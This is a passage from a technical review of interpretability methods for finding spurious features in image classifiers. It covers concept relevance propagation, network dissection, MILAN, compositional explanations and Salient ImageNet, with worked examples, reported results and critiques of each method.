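| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did no better than guessing, so people are poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. Those who saw CRP gave the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because they had more to take in than the single heatmap that each of the other four methods produces.

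CRP's advantage is large, but the maps may not be the only reason for it. The CRP group also saw a short text label for each channel, which a captioning program had suggested and the researchers had corrected where necessary. A label that describes a black edge reveals much of the answer. The participants also knew which cue to look for, so the study measures how well people confirm a known cue rather than discover a new one. Even with this help, the CRP group wrongly concluded that the border mattered in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect.

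### Does one channel carry one concept?

CRP can mask any set of channels, and researchers can adapt it to directions. In these case reports, though, Achtibat and colleagues mostly treat each channel as one concept. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold, and their own examples include several exceptions.

Channel 350 responds to both cars and reptile scales, so a name that mentions only one of them is wrong for some predictions. Channel 361 is easier to defend as a single concept, thin white lines, but that concept is a spurious feature for the class "safe" and a core feature for "spider web".

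Another channel, in the last layer of VGG-16, responds to animals in dry grassland. For a picture of a leopard, its map covered both the vegetation and the animal, so the channel mixes spurious and core features. CRP can partly separate them by tracing relevance to the layer below, where some of the contributing channels responded to leaves, grass and straw, and another to spots. This only helps if the lower channels are less mixed than the one above.

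The opposite problem occurs when a concept spreads over several channels, as the watermark did. Four channels in the last layer of the batch-normalised VGG-16 responded to keys and buttons, and someone grouping channels by their activations might have merged them. But the network used differences between them. Two that responded to round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one that responded to rectangular keys did the reverse.

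Some channels had no clear meaning. For a correctly classified koala, the maps for four of the five most relevant channels highlighted the animal's face, but the example images did not show what those channels responded to there. A CRP map is only as informative as the channel it describes, and the theory of superposition, covered in a later section, gives reasons to expect many channels that mix several concepts.

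### From single predictions to whole classes

CRP explains one prediction at a time, so a cue that appears in a few pictures of a class is easy to miss. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues addressed this in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) with prototypes, which represent typical ways a network arrives at a class.

The method describes each training picture of a class by a list of the relevance scores of every channel in a layer. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the pictures as a few overlapping clusters of points. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, and the picture nearest to it illustrates it. A new prediction that lies far from every prototype is an outlier. The list records how relevant each channel was but not where in the picture it was relevant, so pictures with the same cue can belong to the same cluster even if the cue appears in different places.

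For "carton", the most characteristic channel of the prototype responded to a grey watermark of Chinese characters, an artefact that Anders and colleagues had also found. In a group of outliers showing cats sitting in cartons, cat features raised the network's confidence in "carton". With more prototypes, these pictures had a separate prototype. Other prototypes combined dogs with tennis balls, or white wolves and lynxes with fences.

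A less obvious cue was blur. Many training images for "Windsor tie" have low resolution, and VGG-16 gave this label to a blurry image from an unrelated dataset. The prediction lay close to a prototype of the class because the same blur channel was highly relevant for both. This cue would have been hard to find with a heatmap, because blur is a property of a whole region rather than a distinct object.

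Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether relevance works better than activation for this purpose. They made one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and assigned new pictures to the nearest prototype. For VGG-16, relevance scored 56.4%, against 27.5% for the better of two activation measures. Some advantage is expected because relevance, unlike activation, is calculated starting from a class score. The comparison supports using relevance to sort pictures by class, but it does not measure how many spurious features each would find.

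*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends CRP and the prototypes to networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them.

### Searching for channels with words

With prototypes, a person still has to interpret the channels by looking at pictures. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model for much of this interpretation. Such a model turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to that of its description.

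For each unit, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments. It uses CRP to crop each one to the part that matters for the unit, and then averages the embeddings of the crops. To search for a concept, a user types a word, and the program ranks the units by

similarity(word, unit) − similarity(empty text, unit)

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Subtracting the similarity to an empty text removes whatever any text would have in common with the unit.

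In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a SemanticLens search for "watermark" returned units that respond to watermarks and other text printed over a picture. Dreyer and colleagues write that earlier work had found such units "more or less by chance", which fairly describes the safe example. But SemanticLens chooses its pictures by activation, and for channel 361 those pictures showed webs and whiskers. The lettering appeared only in pictures chosen by relevance, so a search for "watermark" might well have missed that channel.

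A text search also requires someone to suspect the cue. To find unsuspected cues, the researchers compared the units relevant for "ox" with a list of expected concepts, such as horns and fur, and inspected the unmatched units by hand. These responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear with oxen in the training images. The watermark unit was also highly relevant for "safe". CRP had already revealed the watermark in a different network, so the cue probably comes from the dataset rather than a quirk of one model.

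The researchers then generated pictures without an ox and used AUC to measure how well the "ox" logit separated them from real ox pictures. When the generated pictures contained only a person, only a palm tree or only a cart, the AUC stayed above 0.98, so the logit still separated the two sets almost perfectly. With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of the pictures. The cues had a stronger effect in combination, so a test that adds one cue at a time could underestimate their effect.

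In each of 26 further classes, at least one relevant unit matched something other than the valid concepts, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and African American people for "steel drum". This suggests that such cues are common in ImageNet, but does not show how many are harmful. The result depends on which concepts the researchers listed as valid and on how well the vision-language model matches words to pictures. The researchers did not repeat the test with generated pictures for every class.

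Mixed units are a problem here too. If a unit responds to both cars and reptile scales, the average of its embeddings may not be close to either description. SemanticLens can flag such a unit by splitting its pictures into two groups and measuring how far apart their embeddings are, but this does not separate the two concepts inside the network. The researchers found several mixed units in VGG-16 that matched the valid concepts poorly, while larger and more accurate networks tended to have more specialised units. They add that the same procedure could be run on the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units.

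## Measuring units against labelled concepts: network dissection

In the case reports so far, a person or a vision-language model looked at example pictures to work out what a unit responds to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead measures how well each unit's activation map matches concepts that people have already outlined in images. It scores every pair of unit and concept, so researchers can survey a whole layer and not only the units behind one prediction.

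### Broden and the matching score

The outlines come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

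For each unit, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all these positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, filling in the values between neighbouring points. This step is coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, has a map of 14 × 14 values for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.
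4. Mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines of each concept.

The score for the comparison is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels both marked and in the concept) / (pixels marked, in the concept, or both)

Both counts cover the whole dataset except images with no label from the concept's category. A unit is labelled with its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

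This example uses an image of 16 squares and a threshold of 4. The numbers are the unit's activations after enlargement, and bold type marks the squares that people labelled "snow".

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | **7** | **8** | **3** |
| Row 4 | 1 | **2** | **5** | **1** |

Four squares are above the threshold (6, 7, 8 and 5), and six contain snow. Three squares are in both groups and seven are in at least one, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. If we add a second image with five squares of snow and no activation above 4, the intersection is still 3, but the union grows to 12 and the IoU falls to 0.25. Every patch of snow that a unit misses, anywhere in the dataset, therefore lowers its IoU.

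### Which units get a label

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which was trained on photographs from Places205 sorted into 205 kinds of scene. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The phrases came from either network dissection or people. The comparison covered only units that people could interpret.

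| Convolutional layer | Units people could interpret | Accepted phrases from people | Accepted labels from network dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The labels are most reliable in the last layer, but even there raters rejected more than a quarter of them. The kind of concept that units respond to also changes with depth. The longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that 55 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth responded to objects.

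Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. ResNet-152 matched the most different concepts, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet-152 has many more units in that layer, and VGG-16 matched the most concepts relative to layer size. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. Most of the spurious features in the previous two sections come from ImageNet classifiers, for which the method provides fewer labels.

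### The rotation test

A unit might match a concept only because most directions in its layer match some concept. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random combinations of them. The new set was a rotation of the old one, so it kept all the information.

Suppose a layer has two units, one for snow with activation s and one for dogs with activation d. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new units:

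r₁ = (s + d)/√2  and  r₂ = (d − s)/√2

The first unit, r₁, responds to both snow and dogs, so it matches neither concept well. The next layer can still compute exactly what it did before. If the logit was 2s, it is now computed as √2 r₁ − √2 r₂, which equals 2s.

After a full random rotation, the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the upper layers of a scene network, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

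So the units are better places to look for concepts than random directions are. They may not be the best places, because a search could still find directions that match a concept better than any unit does. The number of matches also depends on how the network is trained. Bau and colleagues found far fewer matches in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, although it was slightly more accurate. They suggest that rescaling the activations makes it easier for a network to rotate its units during training.

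### From a label to reliance

A label such as "snow" is evidence only that the unit encodes that concept. To test whether the classifier relies on the unit, researchers have to examine the unit's weight for a class or remove the unit.

Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for 40 human actions on the last-layer activations of a ResNet-152. For each picture, they ranked every unit by its activation times its weight in the classifier. For a picture of fishing, the top units had the labels "person", "tree", "river" and "water". A river is a good candidate for a spurious feature of fishing, because people also walk beside rivers and swim in them. The classifier predicted "cutting vegetables" for a picture of gardening, and one of the top units had responded to the ground as if it were a table.

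Removal also works for units in earlier layers, where no single weight connects a unit to a class. Morcos and colleagues had found that units selective for one class were no more important to a network's overall accuracy than other units. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When a unit that responded to beds was removed from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and 15% for "bedroom". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Lettering is a plausible shortcut for all three classes, though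 the sign on an ambulance is arguably part of the ambulance.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of units in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They set each unit in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell each class from all the others, a test on which guessing scores 50%. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four together lowered accuracy for the class from 81.4% to 64.0%.

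| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes | Choosing among all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all except the 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results were similar for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate images, so chance differences between units are unlikely to explain the result.

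This is strong evidence that each class relies on a small group of units. They conclude that the units' detection of objects is "not spurious", meaning that the units contribute to the predictions, not that the objects belong to the class. Snow is arguably a core feature of a ski resort, while houses and trees may only accompany one. The experiment also measures what the network needs to recognise real ski resorts. Testing whether snow alone triggers the class would require showing the network snowy pictures without a ski resort, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds.

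The units that best matched a concept tended to be important for many classes, while units important for only one class, or none, matched concepts less well. A spurious cue found in only one class, such as a watermark on its pictures, could easily depend on these poorer-matching units, which would make it harder to find with network dissection.

### Logical combinations and copy-and-paste errors

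A single word is often a poor description of a unit. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", but the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas (2020) found this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* by allowing labels to be logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single concepts, adds one concept at a time with AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step.

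Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was expected, because a longer formula has more ways to fit. The formulas were more useful than the increase itself for understanding what kinds of units the layer contains. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, such as various kinds of tower. The other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things, such as bookcases and fire stations.

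They then used the formulas to predict mistakes. The layer feeds directly into the class scores, so they could list the units with the largest weights for a class and look for formulas that seemed out of place. They edited pictures by hand to activate or suppress those units:

- A unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue, the prediction changed to "grotto".
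- A unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".
- Pasting a cradle into a street produced the prediction "fire escape". One unit in the layer responds to both, apparently because of their vertical rails.

Mu and Andreas also showed the edited pictures to an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. The blue water misled several of these networks, which suggests that the cue comes from the training photographs. Only the colour of the water clearly fits the definition of a spurious feature used here. The igloo misled only the ResNet-18, and it doesn't fit the definition because igloos don't accompany clean rooms in photographs. That error arises because one unit responds to two different things.

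Unlike labels, these edits directly test whether the network relies on a concept. But Mu and Andreas present only a handful of successful examples, so it is unclear how often a suspicious formula leads to a real mistake. The effects also depended on the size and position of the pasted object, and the cradle was less reliable than the igloo. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a formula as proof that a network uses a concept, or the lack of one as proof that it doesn't.

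### Written descriptions and the removal of text units

Formulas are still limited to the concepts in Broden. Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which instead generates a short phrase to describe each unit. To train it, they collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the parts of 15 images that activated it most.

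MILAN chooses the phrase d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of image regions that activate the unit. The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions with the phrase, and the second how likely a person is to use the phrase for any unit at all. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "dog noses" has 0.08 for these regions and only 0.001 in general. Then "objects" scores −1.84 and "dog noses" scores −1.14, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

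On four networks whose units were not in MILAN's training data, MILAN's phrases were closer to people's descriptions than network dissection's labels were, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38 versus 0.21 to 0.25. Hernandez and colleagues treat this comparison as a basic check, not as evidence that the phrases are useful, which they tested by planting a cue.

They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training pictures each, and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half the pictures. In the test pictures, the name in the corner was random and usually wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on this data scored 58.8% on the test pictures, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. They then looked for units to remove:

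1. MILAN described 1,024 units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. The researchers removed each of the 300 units on its own and measured the effect on accuracy, using held-out pictures with correct names or none.
3. They removed the units cumulatively, starting with those whose loss did the least harm.

Removing 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, which closed a little under half of the gap. When they ranked all the units by step 2 and ignored the descriptions, the gain was less than one point, so the descriptions helped. However, they used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop removing units. When they made that decision without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

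The experiment shows that descriptions can lead to units that a network relies on, but the researchers already knew the cue and searched for words that named it. They did the same in their study of faces, searching unit descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose". In networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, they found 142 units that responded to unblurred faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary pictures. These counts reflect what the networks encode, but the researchers did not test whether any class depended on those units.

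### Cues that are not on the list

If Broden has no label for watermarks, network dissection can't name a watermark unit. The unit gets either no label or the label of a listed concept that overlaps with it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the corner of a room as an example of something hard to name. They add that a unit may respond to something more specific than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then match "chair" too poorly to count as a match.

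One response is to make the list longer. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a second network to outline 1,825 concepts automatically, so the comparison no longer needed hand-labelled images. But this network makes mistakes, with an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects, and its concepts were still the ones that people had labelled in its training data. MILAN removes the fixed list but depends on its own collection of descriptions. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such methods, notes that this dependence limits MILAN's use on other tasks.

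MILAN's failures include describing a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns" and a unit for crowds as "athletes". In the second case, it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. This mistake is especially unhelpful in a search for spurious features, because the goal is to tell whether a unit responds to the object or to its surroundings. People can instead look at the units of each class without a list of concepts, which is how Singla and Feizi built Salient ImageNet, the subject of the next section.

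### How much a match proves

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Freiesleben makes the most detailed case against reading units as concepts. Freiesleben objects that the best example units have an IoU of only about 30%, and that the cutoff of 0.04 is very low and unjustified. In ResNet, about a quarter of the listed concepts match at least one unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

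The IoU values are hard to interpret without the threshold. Only 0.5% of positions are above it, so if a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit can't score more than about 0.1 even when all its marked pixels lie on the concept. The meaning of a score also depends on how much area the concept covers. At an IoU of 0.04, about 42% of the marked pixels lie on a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, but only about 8% lie on one that covers 0.5%, which is weak support for a label. Freiesleben is therefore right that the cutoff lets in poor matches, but a low score is not always a poor match. Bau and colleagues found that a unit in the VGG-16 scene classifier with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" could separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy.

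Some of the missing concepts may not help with the network's task, since Broden was not made for any particular classifier. Others may be encoded in combinations of units, which network dissection does not examine. A later section explains why networks might encode concepts this way. These two explanations have very different consequences for someone looking for spurious features, but a missing label doesn't show which one is correct.

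Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if removing it takes away the network's ability to use that concept. He considers the effects of removing single units too small, and expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would barely affect ResNet's ability to detect aeroplanes. None of the studies he discusses tested this prediction. In the ski resort experiment, removing 20 units nearly destroyed the network's ability to recognise the class, which answers the objection that the effects are small. But those units were chosen for their importance, not for sharing a label, so the experiment doesn't show that units with the same label jointly carry the concept.

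A search for spurious features can succeed even if Freiesleben is right. A unit's label only has to make someone suspect a cue, which they can then test by editing images. A wrong label wastes some time. Missing a cue is more serious, and the threshold makes this more likely, because a label describes only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues chose this strict threshold because looser ones mostly produce general labels for colours and textures. With a looser threshold, for example, "brown" was the best label for both a unit that responded to horses and one that responded to paintings.

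However, weaker activations also affect predictions. In a network like ResNet-50, the class scores depend on each unit's average activation over the whole image. A unit labelled "horse" could therefore raise a class's score by responding weakly to a brown background, and someone reading the label would have no reason to suspect it.

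## A crowdsourced survey of ImageNet: Salient ImageNet

Finding spurious features only requires knowing whether a unit responds to the object or to something else in the picture. Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to judge this for the most important units of each class. They treated every class the same way, so their results can be counted.

### Choosing the units

The units come from the final layer before the class scores in a robust ResNet-50. A robust network is trained on pictures that have each been altered slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error. This training makes the units easier to interpret. If you alter a picture to increase a unit's activation, the changes usually look like noise in an ordinary network, but in a robust one they bring out recognisable things such as wires. However, in tests by Neuhaus and colleagues, this robust ResNet-50 classified only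 57.9% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one.

With 2,048 units and 1,000 classes, there are about two million pairs of class and unit, far too many for people to inspect. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the units for each class by a score:

importance = (average activation on training pictures that the network assigns to the class) × (weight for the class)

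This is the unit's average contribution to the class's logit. Here are three invented units for "drake", the male duck.

| Unit | Average activation | Weight for "drake" | Importance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| green head | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| reeds | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 |

Suppose the reeds unit has an activation of 2 in a tenth of the pictures and 0 in the rest. In the pictures with reeds, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit, several times what either of the other units adds on average. But averaged over all the pictures, it adds only 0.3. The score therefore favours cues that appear in most pictures of a class over strong cues that appear in a few.

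Singla and Feizi kept the five highest-scoring units for each class. An earlier method looked for units linked to the network's mistakes, so it would miss a spurious feature that helps the network classify every picture correctly.

### What the workers judged

For each pair of class and unit, five Mechanical Turk workers saw the five images that most activated the unit among those the network assigned to the class. Each image came with a heatmap and a copy altered by a program to increase the unit's activation. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs. They decided whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. If at least three of the five chose "separate object" or "background", the unit counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core.

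One vote can decide whether a unit is labeled core or spurious. For a unit of the class "Alpine ibex", a wild goat, three workers saw a mountain and two saw the animal, one of them mentioning its leg and head, so the unit was labeled spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that four of the five units of the class "groom" had very similar top pictures and heatmaps, yet workers voted three of them spurious and one core.

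The workers relied mainly on the heatmaps. Their written reasons use the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. This matters because a heatmap can cover two things at once, as with the cougar and the wires, and the amplified pictures were meant to resolve such cases.

### How many spurious features they found

Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes, mostly ones that networks classified especially well or badly. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, five per class, to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

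*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes. Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, 630 (12.6%) were spurious, spread over 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five units were spurious. The larger dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has more than a million masks, heatmaps that mark where a core or spurious feature lies in an image.

Each label applies to a pair of a unit and a class because a unit's role depends on the class, as it did for the channel that responded to thin white lines. A unit that responds to mountains is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "marmot" and "ski". *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reports that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class.

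### Do five pictures represent a class?

A class has about 1,300 training pictures, of which the workers saw five. To check whether the labels apply more widely, Singla and Feizi took the 65 pictures of the class that activated each spurious unit most. They showed new workers the top five and the bottom five of these, with heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 units (95%), most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

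Singla and colleagues repeated the check with the top 260 pictures and a stricter design, in which workers compared three groups of heatmaps. Core units passed in 96.48% of cases and spurious units in 86.83%, so 83 of the 630 spurious labels failed. Some failures are expected. If a cue appears in only 150 pictures of a class, many of the top 260 will lack it, and their heatmaps will highlight something else. Other failures may come from units that respond to several things. The masks for spurious features are therefore less reliable than those for core features, and the tests below depend on these masks.

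### Testing ordinary networks with noise

Everything up to this point describes the robust network. The workers' answers are about its units, and the importance score uses its weights. Few people would deploy a network with 57.9% accuracy, so the survey is mainly of interest if ordinary networks rely on the same cues. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the masked region of a picture:

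noisy picture = x + σ (m × z)

Here x is the picture, z is random noise, and m is the mask, which runs from 0 where the unit did not respond to 1 where it responded most. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Salient ImageNet uses noise rather than black patches, which networks never see in training. At σ = 0.25 a person can still easily recognise the contents of the picture.

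They then measured how far noise on each unit's region lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on that unit's 65 pictures. The network recognised 95.4% of the training pictures of drakes. Noise on either of the two spurious regions, one of which was water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points (27 of the 65 pictures). Noise on any of the three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points (three pictures). In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

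This comparison is flawed because water covers more of a picture than a duck's head, so the same σ adds more total noise. Singla and Feizi checked for this by raising σ in the core regions until the total change to the picture was about as large as in the spurious region. They describe the trends as similar, but their figures vary by class. The table shows how many points accuracy fell for one core and one spurious region of each class.

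| Class | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, matched noise | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| ringlet (a butterfly) | 0.0 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| house finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| coucal (a bird) | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| jacamar (a bird) | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

For the drake, the ringlet and the ostrich, the spurious region still matters more. For the other three birds the order reverses, so their large spurious drops may only reflect the size of the region. The matched test isn't perfectly fair either, because concentrating the same amount of noise in a small area could be especially destructive.

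A unit's importance in the robust network also does not reliably predict what an ordinary network uses. The top-ranked unit for "bullet train" was spurious, but adding noise to its region made the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify only one more picture in 65. Doing the same for a spurious unit that ranked fifth for "sandbar" made it misclassify 39 more. Ordinary networks also differ from one another. When Singla and colleagues added noise to a background region in pictures of three-toed sloths, accuracy fell by 64.6 points for a ResNet-50, 24.6 for an EfficientNet-B7 and only 4.6 for a vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and compares them with each other.

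A label in Salient ImageNet therefore marks a cue that an ordinary network may rely on, and someone still has to test whether it does. The test can rule out labeled cues but can't find new ones. If an ordinary network uses a cue that the robust network ignores, the test adds no noise to that cue and the survey doesn't reveal it.

### Comparing 42 networks

Singla and colleagues also acknowledge that the original noise test measured the effects of core and spurious noise on different sets of images, and that the spurious masks often overlapped with the object. Adding "spurious" noise could therefore lower accuracy partly by corrupting the object itself.

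In their revised test, they combined the core masks of each picture, enlarged the result to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious. They measured accuracy twice, with noise outside the object (C) and with noise on the object (S). A network that relies on the object should have a high C and a low S. Some networks tolerate noise anywhere, which makes the gap small, so the paper divides the gap by the largest one possible for a network with the same average:

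relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(A, 1 − A)), where A = (C + S)/2

For an ordinary ResNet-50, C is 0.845 and S is 0.576, so A is 0.71 and the result is 0.269/0.579 = 0.46. Across 42 networks, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers averaged 0.23. Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features.

| Network | No noise | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object | Relative core sensitivity |
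|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

The conclusion is doubtful for a network like DeiT. Noise outside the object lowered its accuracy by about one point, compared with almost eight for the ResNet-50. Its score is low because noise on the object hardly affected it either, and a three-point difference isn't evidence of reliance on the background, even after dividing by the largest possible gap. The revised test also no longer uses the spurious labels, so it measures reliance on everything around the object, whether or not a worker identified a cue there.

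### Ranking photographs by their cues

Wang and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the revised test, later objected that noisy pictures are unnatural, that the results depend heavily on the amount of noise, and that comparing networks is unfair because some have seen noise in training. They replaced the noise test with one that uses unaltered photographs.

They score each picture of a class by its spuriosity, which is the average of

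(activation of the unit − its average for the class) / its standard deviation for the class

over the units that workers judged spurious for that class. If a picture is two standard deviations above average on one such unit and one below on another, its spuriosity is 0.5. For "otter", the pictures with the highest spuriosity show rippling water, and those with the lowest show otters on land. The "spurious gap" is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

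All 89 networks in the study did worse on the low-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 points on average over the 357 classes. The gaps varied much more between classes than between networks. The average correlation between two networks' class-by-class gaps was 0.69. Wang and colleagues argue that the cues come mainly from the training data, so one robust network is enough to find cues that matter for others.

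This is the best available support for carrying the labels over to ordinary networks, but the rankings contain only cues that the robust network encodes, so they can't be used to count the others. Wang and colleagues reply that what a robust network doesn't encode is mostly meaningless adversarial patterns, but they don't test this. The gap also comes from comparing different photographs. Otters on land may be smaller or in more unusual poses, which would make them harder for every network to recognize, whether or not it relies on water. The pictures of horses with hurdles raised the same problem.

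The gap was negative for 15.7% of the classes, so networks did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for the highest-ranked pictures, because these show a whole car and ImageNet has several classes for cars. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked pictures contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. Many of the errors on these pictures are reasonable answers, because the label is ambiguous.

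The two tests also gave conflicting results for CLIP, a family of vision-language models that can classify pictures by comparing them with the class names. CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity in the noise test, which suggests that they rely heavily on spurious features. On unaltered photographs, CLIP models did better on low-spuriosity pictures than their accuracy on high-spuriosity ones would predict, and by a wider margin than any other group. The second result deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on tolerance to noise. In both tests, robust networks relied on spurious features somewhat more than ordinary ones did. That may help in searching for candidate spurious features, but it is another reason not to assume that the robust network's weights describe an ordinary network.

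Ranking a new dataset requires only the robust network's activations and a newly trained last layer, so Wang and colleagues could also look for cues beyond ImageNet. In a collection of face photographs, they found that a suit and tie was a cue for the class "male" and the colour pink was a cue for "female".

### What a cutoff at five units misses

Among the five most important units for each of the original 232 classes, Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. They conclude that a thorough search may need more than five units per class. The survey therefore can't give the total number of spurious features in ImageNet, and a class without a spurious label may still have a spurious feature at rank six or lower.

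Salient ImageNet also warns that its method may not work for cues without a specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. The blur in pictures of the class "Windsor tie" is another such cue.

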